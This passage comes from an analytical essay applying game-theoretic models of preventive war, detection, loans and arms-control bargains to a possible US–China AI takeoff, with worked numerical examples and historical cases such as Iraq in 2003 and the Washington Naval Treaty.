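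Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that attacks or threats slow AI by six months or more.

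By his definitions, though, the first two steps are enough to cause a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. That figure would fall to 15 percent if each of the three estimates were ten points lower and rise to 39 percent if each were ten points higher. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone who doubted MAIM in 2025 still takes the possibility of attacks seriously.

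### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts ways to avert an attack on AI development into denial, punishment and positive inducements, each of which changes a different part of the potential attacker's calculation.

Denial means making an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers q, or making recovery faster, which shortens D. Clark quotes the RAND study's suggestion of "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM centres on resilience, along with mutual promises not to attack, better intelligence and continued investment in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI sector, as well as the means to counter a rival's new AI-enabled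 weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

The transition to better defences can be dangerous, because a rival may attack before they are ready. If the shift in the original example were three years away, and a strike would lose the attacker 0.8 of a year's stake for an even chance of a five-year delay, the declining state would do best to wait two years. A strike then would gain just as much, and the loss would come later. Waiting would also leave time for a settlement or for evidence that the threat was exaggerated. But if new defences would cut the chance of success to 10 percent within those two years, a later strike would not be worthwhile, and the declining state would do best to attack now. A state can avoid this problem by building its defences before its rival becomes alarmed.

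Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want each state's AI projects to remain vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent a race. Delaney shows that the choice between these aims depends on judgements outside the models, including how bad a nuclear war would be, whether developers could make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States.

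The threat of retaliation raises an attacker's expected loss, but, as Mueller notes, the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. In the example, an even chance of a five-year delay is worth 1.1 to the attacker. Certain retaliation that inflicted a loss of 2 would deter the strike, but if the victim has only a 40 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and the strike is worthwhile. An attacker who expects to be identified may still doubt the threat because, as in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, a state that has suffered one blow may prefer a quick settlement to a long war.

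Positive inducements, such as Mueller's examples of transparency and agreements to share technology, make peace more attractive than an attack. Sharing technology can also reduce the shift in power. If it limited the rise in p to 0.65 instead of 0.8, an even chance of permanently preventing the rise would be worth 0.93 instead of 2.0. A two-year delay would still be worth 0.37, down from 0.45, so a rival that would lose very little by sabotage might use it anyway.

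## Judging whether the rival could see the shift coming and deter it

In the models so far, power shifts by itself and both states know that it will. But somebody has to decide to start a large AI project, and a rival may not notice. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models such a case. The shift is endogenous, meaning that it results from a state's own decision to invest, so a state that expects to be attacked for investing can decide not to.

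### A shift that a state chooses

The model has four steps:

1. The rising state decides whether to pay for a new capability, which will improve its chance of winning a war only after a delay.
2. The declining state receives an imperfect signal of what its rival has done, so it may miss an investment.
3. The declining state either attacks before the capability arrives or offers a division of the stake.
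4. If there is no war, any investment matures and the two states bargain again under the new balance of power.

In the earlier example, δ is 0.96, d is 0.2, and a war would destroy 500 of a stream worth 2,500. An investment costing 100 would raise the rising state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95 a year later, and so its war value from 1,000 to 1,900. The declining state makes the offers, so in peace the rising state receives only its war value. If the investment goes unnoticed, the rising state gains 0.96 × 900 = 864, and its rival loses the same amount.

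Suppose first that the declining state sees every investment. It would lose the 500 that war destroys if it attacked, but more than 800 if it let the investment mature, so its threat to attack is credible. For the rising state, investing would mean spending 100 to provoke a war that leaves it no better off, so it doesn't invest, and the two states stay at peace.

A smaller investment doesn't lead to war either. If it would raise p only to 0.6, the rising state would gain 192, which is still more than the 100 it costs. The declining state won't fight a war that destroys 500 to save 192, so it lets the investment mature and accepts worse terms.

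Debs and Monteiro's two conditions follow from these cases. The rising state will want to invest only if its gain exceeds the cost of the investment, and a preventive war makes sense only if that gain exceeds what the war would destroy. With a proportional cost of war, the second condition is

Δ > d/(δ(1 − d))

which is 0.26 in the example. This is Powell's threshold without its small first term, which drops out because a state that has noticed nothing goes on paying its rival the usual share this year.

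With perfect observation, peace therefore holds for a shift of any size. The same jump to 0.95 would make war unavoidable if nobody had chosen it, because a threat could not deter it.

### Why hidden investments cause war

Now suppose that the declining state detects only half of all investments, though it never has a false alarm. If it attacked only when it detected an investment, the rising state could invest 100 for an even chance of gaining 864. The rising state would therefore invest, and the declining state could no longer assume it was safe when it detected nothing. But the declining state can't attack every time it detects nothing, because the rising state would then stop investing and each war would destroy 500 for no benefit.

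In equilibrium, neither state is predictable. The declining state attacks without evidence just often enough to make investing barely worthwhile, and the rising state invests just often enough to make such attacks barely worthwhile. If s is the chance of detection, G the gain from an unnoticed investment and k its cost, the threat of attack deters investment completely when (1 − s)G ≤ k, which here requires s to be at least 88 percent. Below that level, the declining state is willing to attack without evidence once it puts the chance that its rival is investing at 500/864, or 58 percent.

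| Chance of detection | Chance that the rising state invests | Chance of war | Share of wars that hit a state that wasn't investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 88% | 42% |
| 50% | 73% | 85% | 24% |
| 80% | 87% | 83% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | No wars |

Preventing war takes much better detection than preventing mistaken attacks does. The rising state even invests more often as detection improves, because a rival that sees nothing becomes less suspicious. These percentages come from a very stylized game and aren't forecasts. The more robust conclusion is that moderately good intelligence may not be enough to prevent war.

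Mistaken attacks are more common when war is less destructive. If war would destroy 10 percent of the stream instead of 20, a 26 percent suspicion that the rival was investing would justify an attack without evidence. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the share of wars that hit a state that wasn't investing would rise from 24 to 56 percent. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming.

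### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq. Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons until the Gulf War of 1991 and later obstructed inspectors, so the United States could not be sure whether it had resumed. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been far harder to coerce, and the Bush administration expected a short and fairly cheap war.

United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no proof of a revived programme, but the administration did not accept this as proof that there was none. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The model can account for such an attack without assuming that the leaders were irrational. In the example, a 12 percent suspicion is enough to justify a war that would destroy only 5 percent of the stream.

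The case is a weaker test of the theory because the administration had other motives and often presented the evidence as stronger than it was. This makes it hard to tell whether the government attacked because it couldn't rule out a weapons programme or would have attacked anyway. The war also cost far more than its planners expected, so even a rational calculation would have given them a bad answer, because their estimate of d was wrong.

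### When observation isn't enough

Krainin replied that shifts lasting many years can cause war even without uncertainty. That result fits decades of economic growth, which a government can't easily cancel, while the earlier one fits a weapons programme, which a government can cancel under threat. AI has features of both. Somebody has to approve each large data centre or training run, but companies do so for commercial reasons and would not stop merely because a foreign government was alarmed.

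Deterrence also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, war always prevents the power shift, but a strike on data centres might fail. Suppose the declining state is certain to detect the investment, but a strike has only an even chance of stopping it. The rising state can then expect 432 from an investment that costs 100, so it goes ahead. The declining state will still strike if the strike costs less than the 432 it can expect to save. Unless they can make a deal, the two states then end up in conflict despite perfect observation. For a threat to deter this investment, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of success has to reach 88 percent.

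A rival may also have good intelligence about an AI project, including its data centres, and still not know what the project's owner would do with it. Patell and Guest model this second kind of uncertainty. In their model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival knows only how likely each is. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack before the leading state gains a decisive advantage.

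Uncertainty can also make peace more likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and keep updating their estimates. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard models. A government unsure how much AI will matter has a reason to wait and learn more, but the declining state in Debs and Monteiro's model does not, because its rival could present it with a finished capability while it waits.

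### How much warning a takeoff would give

A rival has to notice a takeoff, decide what to do and prepare an attack before the takeoff ends. Suppose it reviews its intelligence every three months, has a 25 percent chance of recognising the takeoff at each review, and needs six months to act. The next table shows how likely the rival is to recognise a takeoff in time. It assumes that the size of the shift is fixed and that any attack would succeed.

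| Length of takeoff | Useful reviews | Chance of recognising it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0% |
| 1 year | 2 | 44% |
| 2 years | 6 | 82% |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 90% |
| 5 years | 18 | 99% |

With the 88 percent requirement from the earlier example, the threat of attack would deter a takeoff of two and a half years or more. A takeoff of one or two years leaves the rival enough time to become alarmed and attack, but the rival might miss it, so the rising state is tempted to try. The boundary would move if reviews were better or preparations slower. The table also assumes that each review has an independent chance of detecting the takeoff. But a rival that concealment has fooled once will probably be fooled again, which would push the boundary towards longer takeoffs.

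A six-month takeoff leaves the rival no time to respond once it begins, so it can cause a preventive war only if the rival expects it. A government that believed another state could go from ordinary AI to a decisive advantage in six months would know that it had to attack before the takeoff began, when there was nothing yet to detect. Expecting a very fast takeoff can therefore be more dangerous than experiencing one. This case is the first row of the previous table, where war is most likely and 42 percent of wars hit a state that wasn't investing.

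Delaney also thinks the length of the takeoff matters, because China may be caught by surprise if it is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. He thinks a takeoff of months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He expects China to follow American projects closely, since the projects' security probably isn't good enough to keep Chinese spies out.

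He gives three reasons why China might still fail to respond in time. A large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump, though steady past progress makes this unlikely. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right projects without recognising the threat. And striking a rival's civilian AI projects would require a radical change in Chinese military policy, which might come too late. In the table, the first two would lower the chance of recognition, and the third would extend the time needed to act beyond six months.

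Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance of an attack that delays American AI by at least six months. This is below the 88 percent chance of being stopped that would deter the rising state from investing in the example. That threshold is so high partly because the rising state gets only its war value in peace, so it loses nothing from an attack except the wasted investment. If the two states instead split evenly what they save by not fighting, the rising state would also lose 250 from war, and a 69 percent chance of attack would be enough to deter it.

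A 42 percent chance is below both figures, and a six-month delay is much milder than being stopped for good. On these numbers, the United States would go ahead and China would attack in a large minority of cases. But Delaney thinks that if Washington judged an attack very likely and expected to back down afterwards, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Hiding the project, however, would recreate the uncertainty that causes war in Debs and Monteiro's model.

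### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, no state can race to build it without a significant risk of war between great powers. They allow three exceptions but doubt that any would hold: the rival might not realize what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think it could win the race itself.

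They reject the first exception as inconsistent, because the usual argument for an American project is that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which assumes that China understands its importance. This is a good reply to that argument, but awareness comes in degrees, and Washington could race because it expects Beijing to grasp the importance of superintelligence later. If Beijing did so halfway through a two-year takeoff, it would have the warning time of a one-year takeoff, and its chance of recognising the danger in time would fall from 82 percent to 44.

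On secrecy, they point out that a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Recent work on detecting hidden data centres mostly supports them on hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding a facility with computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult but can't be ruled out. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them, and the paper estimates that tracing much of the rest would leave about a million unaccounted for.

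A facility of that size would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A search for unusual demand on the power grid might reveal the facility, but some military reactors produce that much electricity, so a state could generate the power covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put such a facility underwater if it accepted high costs and solved the problem of frequent hands-on repairs. Repairs would be much easier in a disused mine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which are harder to find.

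A rival that found the data centres would still not know what they were being used for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that anyone can distinguish civilian from military uses of computing power from outside signals alone. This matters most if a takeoff comes from better software running on chips that a company already owns, because satellite images would show no change. It also weakens the assumption that a rival never raises a false alarm. An ordinary commercial data centre can look much like part of a bid for dominance, so a nervous government could take it as evidence and attack a state that was making no such bid.

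Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. If they are right and rivals are certain to detect such a project, Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that the threat of attack will prevent the race, as long as an attack would work. A state that raced anyway would face the war that Katzke and Futerman warn of. They conclude that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they thought others were racing.

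The third exception, a close race, removes the motive for preventive war because neither state expects its position to get worse. Katzke and Futerman object that the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare resources for safety. The race would also have to stay close, but a fast takeoff widens the leader's advantage, and the trailing state may discover this with little time left to act.

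Spying could keep the race close, so that a state that steals its rival's models doesn't need to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the United States fails to stop Chinese spying, China may keep up, and if it succeeds, China may resort to force. The extreme security needed to stop spying would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy. Delaney doubts that stolen models would be enough for China to keep up, because it has less computing power to run them. He also notes that Russia, which can't otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason to attack than China does.

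They expect gradual progress to be safer for a different reason. Rivals would foresee the outcome of the race and could intervene long before anyone had a decisive advantage. The technology would also spread between countries, so none would be likely to pull far ahead. But intervention need not be peaceful, and Krainin's result still applies if the growth is large and nobody can stop it.

### Would faster progress be safer?

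In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster move to human-level AI could make war less likely if states could observe it. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before such AI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do or intend to do. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Once human-level AI exists, she expects it to help governments simulate crises and predict how an opponent will react.

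We can express her point about time as a yearly risk. If the ambiguous period carried a 5 percent chance of war each year, the total chance would be about 40 percent over ten years and about 10 percent over two. But shortening the period lowers the total risk only if moving faster doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If the yearly risk on the two-year path rose to about 23 percent, that path would be as dangerous as the ten-year one.

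Brundage gives reasons to expect a higher yearly risk. The Cold War became fairly stable only after long investment in diplomacy, military contacts and ideas such as mutual assured destruction. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, which might push a frightened state to strike on incomplete information. Competition also encourages developers to cut corners. He reports that outside testing of new models lasted days or weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

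Kreps assumes that full human-level AI is 15 to 30 years away, which looks too long now that AI agents do a substantial share of AI research. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his timing is closer to right, much less of the ambiguous period is left, so speeding through it would reduce risk by less than Kreps supposes.

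Kreps's argument combines speed with transparency, but Debs and Monteiro's model supports only the claim about transparency, because transparency raises the chance of detection while speed leaves a rival fewer opportunities to look. The collection's editors note that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Kreps assumes a moderate amount of transparency, such as published test results and information about computing power. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy.

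Even mutual transparency could be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes an AI catastrophe more likely, because the competitors spend less on safety. The catastrophe in that model is an accident, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that observation can avert a preventive attack. But a government that opened its AI projects to reassure a rival might make both sides race harder.

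## Judging whether a deal could remove the incentive

In the models so far, the rising state can offer its rival only the current year's stake. It can't pay now out of future earnings or give up any of the power it is about to gain. Real states sometimes do both. If a rising AI power could too, a takeoff that makes war unavoidable in the models might still be peaceful.

### Borrowing against future power

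Krainin, Ramsay and Wang ask in *War with Sovereign Debt* whether a rising state could borrow against what it will earn later. In their example, the discount factor is 0.95, the rising state will have an even chance of winning a war after the shift, and a war would cost it half a year's worth of the stake. Fighting after the shift would be worth 9.5 years of the stake to it, or about nine years' worth when discounted to today. If it could borrow against that sum, it could raise about ten years' worth in total, including this year's stake. The standard model lets it hand over only this year's stake, about a tenth as much.

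In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 and the stake is worth 100 a year. The declining state can expect 1,000 from fighting now, so the loan has to cover the difference between 1,000 and the best credible offer.

| Duration of the shift | Best offer without a loan | Loan needed to prevent war |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 638 | 362 |
| 1 year | 676 | 324 |
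| 3 years | 819 | 181 |
| 5 years | 951 | 49 |
| 6 years | 1,013 | None |

In the one-year case, the rising state would borrow a little over three years' worth of the stake. After the shift it could count on at least 76 a year, so at 4 percent interest it could repay the debt in about five years. It would prefer borrowing to war at any interest rate up to about 22 percent. Even a one-year takeoff therefore need not end in war if someone is willing to lend to the rising state.

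Krainin and colleagues show why lenders might refuse. In their model the rise in power is uncertain, and if it doesn't happen the state may be unable to repay. Suppose lenders can earn 4 percent elsewhere and expect repayment only if the shift happens, which they think is 25 percent likely. To borrow 100, the state must promise to repay 416. Among shifts of the same expected size, the unlikely but extreme ones are therefore the most dangerous. Krainin and colleagues give a nuclear weapons programme as an example, and a bid for a decisive advantage through AI would also fit.

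Higher interest rates also make war more likely, because lenders then have better uses for their money than financing a deal. An AI boom could raise rates in this way, since investors who expected enormous returns from data centres would demand high interest to finance a payment to a foreign rival.

The model also assumes that the rising state repays whenever it can, because it will want to borrow again. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might never need another loan, and nobody could force it to repay the old one. Lenders would foresee this, so they are least likely to lend when the shift is largest.

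The declining state can't provide the loan itself either, because it has no more reason to trust its rival to repay a debt than to share the stake later. Krainin and colleagues prove that loans between states that could be drawn into the conflict can't always prevent war. The money has to come from a lender outside the conflict, and few large lenders would stay out of one between the United States and China.

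Without a loan, a rising AI power could still pay with assets it already owns, such as gold, territory or chips. A promised share of future AI profits would be worth little, because a later government could cancel it. A faster takeoff requires a larger payment and leaves less time to arrange it. A government would have to persuade its public within months to pay a rival several years' worth of the stake.

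### Giving up some of the power

Handing over chips would both compensate the rival and reduce the shift in power. Chadefaux asks why a rising state wouldn't always make this kind of transfer. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over the military resources that determine each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. He proves that they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. A state that has given up the resources can't demand more later, so its promise of moderation becomes credible.

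In the example, a one-year jump to 0.95 causes war. If the rising state gave up enough to stop at 0.75, its war value next year would be 1,500 instead of 1,900. It could then credibly offer 100 now and 1,000 next year, worth 1,060 today, and the declining state would accept.

Chadefaux's cases include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, but it agreed to destroy ships, including some unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, dealt with the industries behind military power by placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. This let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning of any rearmament. Neither case proves that the bargain prevented a war, since Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace anyway. Chadefaux also notes that the arms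 control of the 1930s failed to stop Germany's rise. But he suspects that many successful bargains go unnoticed, because states often hold back quietly when they know that further growth would alarm a rival.

For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed limit on chips or on training new models. Chadefaux lists several conditions under which such bargains fail, and most of them apply here.

One objection is that a state can't hand back what its researchers know. Chadefaux replies that knowledge wins wars only in combination with material things, so a state can offset an advantage in one by giving up some of the other. He suggests a formula in which power equals M^α × I^(1 − α), where M is material strength and I is everything immaterial. Suppose M is computing power, I is the quality of AI software, and the two count equally. If the leader's software were 2.5 times as good as its rival's, as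 it would be at the recent pace of progress, the leader would have to cut its computing power by 60 percent to cancel the advantage. With the 40-fold lead calculated earlier for a fast takeoff, it would have to switch off 39 of every 40 chips.

Some capabilities also can't be divided. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. If one AI capability would decide a war, a limit that permits it won't reassure the rival, but the leader may feel exposed without it.

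A deal is also harder to reach because the same AI could raise incomes and win wars. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and a country that expects AI to transform its economy has a similar reason to refuse to slow its AI development. When wealth and power are inseparable, his guarantee of peace can fail if the rising state is less patient than its rival, as described earlier.

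A concession to one rival can also weaken a state against others. If the United States limited its AI to satisfy China, it would lose some of its advantage over Russia too. Concessions can provoke opposition at home as well. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up naval agreement in 1930 and became the target of an assassination attempt the same year. A leader who survives such opposition still can't bind a successor.

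The speed of takeoff matters most if a state breaks the agreement. Replacing a scrapped battleship takes years, but a state that had only paused AI training would still have its chips and could resume almost at once. A five-year takeoff would give its rival time to notice and respond, but a six-month takeoff would end before a rival that needed six months to prepare could attack. Limits that remove hardware are more reassuring than limits on its use, though they also cost more.

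### Why AI is hard to inspect

Chadefaux's proof assumes that each state knows what the other has given up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would have to examine the software itself. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so the inspection would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the agreement.

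Nuclear power differs on the second point because international inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Governments could therefore accept inspections. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would fail.

They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware and produce reasoning that people can check. Companies would join to gain access to government contracts, and outsiders would have to follow the rules to obtain the members' military technology. Long-range missiles and space rockets also once looked alike, but they became easy to tell apart after the United States and the Soviet Union moved missiles into underground silos for protection and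 kept space rockets above ground.

The missile case is encouraging, but neither government had to sacrifice anything to be observed, since silos also protected the missiles. A state that wanted to hide military AI would gain by leaving out the watermark. The cartel also wouldn't limit the shift in power. A civilian AI system that designed better sensors or weapons could change the military balance without being part of a weapon.

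Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. Those assumptions fit a slow takeoff or a close race. In a fast takeoff, a small lead could grow large before the members had agreed on standards. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, which would leave inspectors very little time to detect the change.

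### Slowing the rival without war

A declining state that can't get an agreement may try to slow the shift in power by force. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) uses the term for low-level conflict that weakens a rising state, and shows that it can prevent a more destructive preventive war.

In the example, a five-year takeoff forces war and a six-year takeoff doesn't. If the declining state could use sabotage to lengthen the takeoff from five years to six, a deal worth 1,013 would become possible, compared with 1,000 from war. The sabotage would prevent war as long as the two states together lost less than 13 from it, or about seven weeks' worth of the stake. With a one-year takeoff, sabotage would have to add five years. A faster takeoff therefore requires far more effective sabotage and leaves less time to carry it out.

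In one of Schram's cases, Israel attacked a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, and no war followed. In the other two, the United States carried out operations against Iraq after 1991 but still invaded in 2003, and Russia carried out operations in Ukraine from 2014 but still launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Hassling may have postponed those wars, but it didn't remove the reasons for them.

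Hassling, or using limited force short of war, can also encourage the military investment it is meant to stop. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) models a rising state that chooses how much to invest in new military technology without knowing exactly what its rival can do short of war. If the rival becomes better at hassling, the rising state may conclude that the worst likely response is a limited strike. It might refuse to expand its programme by 10 percent if that raised the risk of war by 10 percent, but accept the same added risk for a 90 percent expansion.

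Schram suggests that this happened in Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Saddam Hussein turned away inspectors. The operation succeeded, but it may have convinced him that further defiance would bring only more bombing. By the same logic, a government that expected only cyberattacks on its data centres might race harder than one that feared war.

Export controls are a non-violent counterpart to hassling. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and the effect on the incentive for war depends on whose power is about to grow. If China is closing the gap, the United States is the declining state, and the controls slow the shift as hassling does. If the United States is about to pull far ahead, the controls make the shift larger. In the example, if they raised the American chance of winning after the takeoff from 0.75 to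 0.85, a shift that could not have forced war at any speed would force it if it took three years or less.

Vaynman and Volpe doubted in 2025 that the controls would stop China from approaching parity, citing competitive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If they are right, the controls have little effect on the shift in either direction. Controls also work slowly, because they restrict the supply of new chips. A takeoff driven by better software on existing chips could be over before a shortage had much effect.

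Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a remedy that reduces the value of winning a war without changing the shift in power. The paper is mainly about trade war. A barrier holds down the value of a shared market, and the rising state decides whether to remove it. The winner of a war takes the whole market, but the barrier then stays in place permanently. Keeping the barrier until power has shifted therefore reduces what the rival could win by fighting and gives it more reason to wait.

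How much the barrier must destroy depends on the size of the shift. Suppose two evenly matched states have a δ of 0.96, and the declining state would lose one year's worth of the stake by going to war. To keep the peace, the barrier must destroy about 16 percent of the market's value if that state's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.1, and 89 percent if it is about to fall by 0.45. A barrier doesn't delay the shift, so it is of little use against one that is large and sudden.

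Liu and Wen apply the model to the United States and China. Trade barriers were high before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States tolerated China's rise. The barriers then fell, trade boomed, and in 2018 the United States started a trade war. This sequence fits the model but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because Liu and Wen also say that after 2001 power shifted faster and confrontation became less damaging to the United States. An AI version is hard to imagine. The leader would have to leave most of the disputed wealth unrealised, and its rival would have to believe that a war would permanently prevent that wealth from being realised.

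### Promising restraint

The remaining option is for the leading state to gain its full advantage and convince others that it won't abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that they would survive, using the model described earlier, in which a rival can't tell whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive.

In this model, a state can't prove its good intentions by spending money. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one, because it plans to exploit its advantage later. It will therefore pay for any signal a restrained state would, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces.

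A penalty that applies only if the leading state breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive state would gain from domination. Reputational damage is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no means of punishing a state that had become more powerful than them.

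Intentions can also change. Even if the present government is sincere, its successor may not be, and power may change what leaders want. In the model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, a chance above 10 percent is enough.

Patell and Guest consider a range of measures that might still help, especially in combination.

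| Measure | How it would work | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on war powers | Congress has a say before any first strike | Presidents have used force without its approval, and a brief strike without soldiers might fall outside the law |
| AI that respects sovereignty | Developers train systems to refuse to help attack another state's independence | Refusals are unreliable and hard to verify, and the AI might help build a successor without the rule |
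| Escrow | The leader keeps many of its chips in another country, uses them remotely, and loses them if it breaks its promise | The loss might look trivial after AI-driven growth, or the leader might seize the chips back |
| Active shields | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | The leader could keep other weapons, and either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike triggers the shutdown of the leader's own key systems, such as military data centres | A rival could fake the trigger, and the leader could build new systems without it |

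The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. They are more hopeful about modest measures, because a small improvement in trust may be enough for a rival that is only unsure of the danger. In the earlier six-year case, a rival that saw a 10 percent chance of losing everything after the shift would attack. If restraint lowered that chance to 2 percent in the rival's eyes, peace would be worth about 1,003 to the rival, just above the 1,000 it could expect from war.

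The same measures would not prevent war over a one-year takeoff. Even a rival that did not fear for its survival could expect only 676 from peace, because the stronger state could still take most of the stake by hard bargaining. To prevent war, the leading state would also have to commit to a generous division of the stake, which goes well beyond the restraint that Patell and Guest propose.

A fast takeoff also leaves less time to build trust. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state's reputation changes slowly and that rivals give more weight to its actions than to its words. Technical guarantees also take time. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware able to restrict what AI systems can do may take several years to develop, so a government that started at the beginning of a one-year takeoff would finish too late.

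## Checking the models against history and experiments

Nobody can yet test these formulas on an AI takeoff, so the evidence must come from past shifts in power and laboratory bargaining games. A good test would vary the size of a shift and its speed separately, but few tests manage this. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), lists the rate of a state's decline and how far behind it expects to fall as separate influences on its motive to attack.

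### How fast power has moved in the past

In his work on long-term shifts, Krainin reports Powell's finding that the largest single-year shift in the balance between two great powers from 1816 to 1990 was 6.8 percent, between Britain and Russia from 1925 to 1926. Fewer than 1 percent of the pairs at peace moved more than 5 percent in a year.

These figures measure national strength, because nobody can observe p. Even if we treat 6.8 percent as 6.8 percentage points of p, it is only about a quarter of the 28-point jump that made war unavoidable in the one-step example. A 6.8-point jump would force war between evenly matched states only if the war destroyed about 4 percent of the stake or less. The one-step threshold therefore explains few, if any, past wars between great powers. The lower limit of three points a year, which applies when the rising state makes all the offers, falls within the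 historical range.

A takeoff could be far outside that range. If p rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in one year, the shift would be more than six times as large as the record. The middle values chosen earlier, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 over six years, average five points a year for six years, and almost no peaceful pair of states has exceeded that pace for even one year.

The theorems hold at any speed if their assumptions do, but the assumptions are harder to believe when power shifts as quickly as it would in a fast takeoff. Two rivals whose relative strength changes by about a point a year can track the change by watching budgets, military exercises and other countries' wars, and they have time to reach similar estimates of p. In a one-year takeoff they would have to guess. Evidence about how well governments handled slow shifts may therefore not apply to fast ones.

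The record probably also leaves out some of the fastest shifts. A country's first nuclear weapon may be the closest precedent for a decisive AI capability, but it would barely change a broad measure of national strength. And if Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of attack deters visible build-ups, the most dangerous shifts are missing because no state attempted them.

### Do states attack rivals they expect to grow?

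The preventive motive depends on what leaders expect, which is hard to measure. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that the more a state's expected chance of winning a future war increased, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

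This supports the role of size, measured as the theory requires, by the expected change in p. It doesn't show whether a rise of 20 points is more dangerous over two years than over ten. The forecasts are also the researchers' own, and a government of the time may have expected something different. Selection could hide part of the effect. A rising state that feared an attack may have made concessions or slowed its build-up, and its case then counts as a large expected shift that led to no war.

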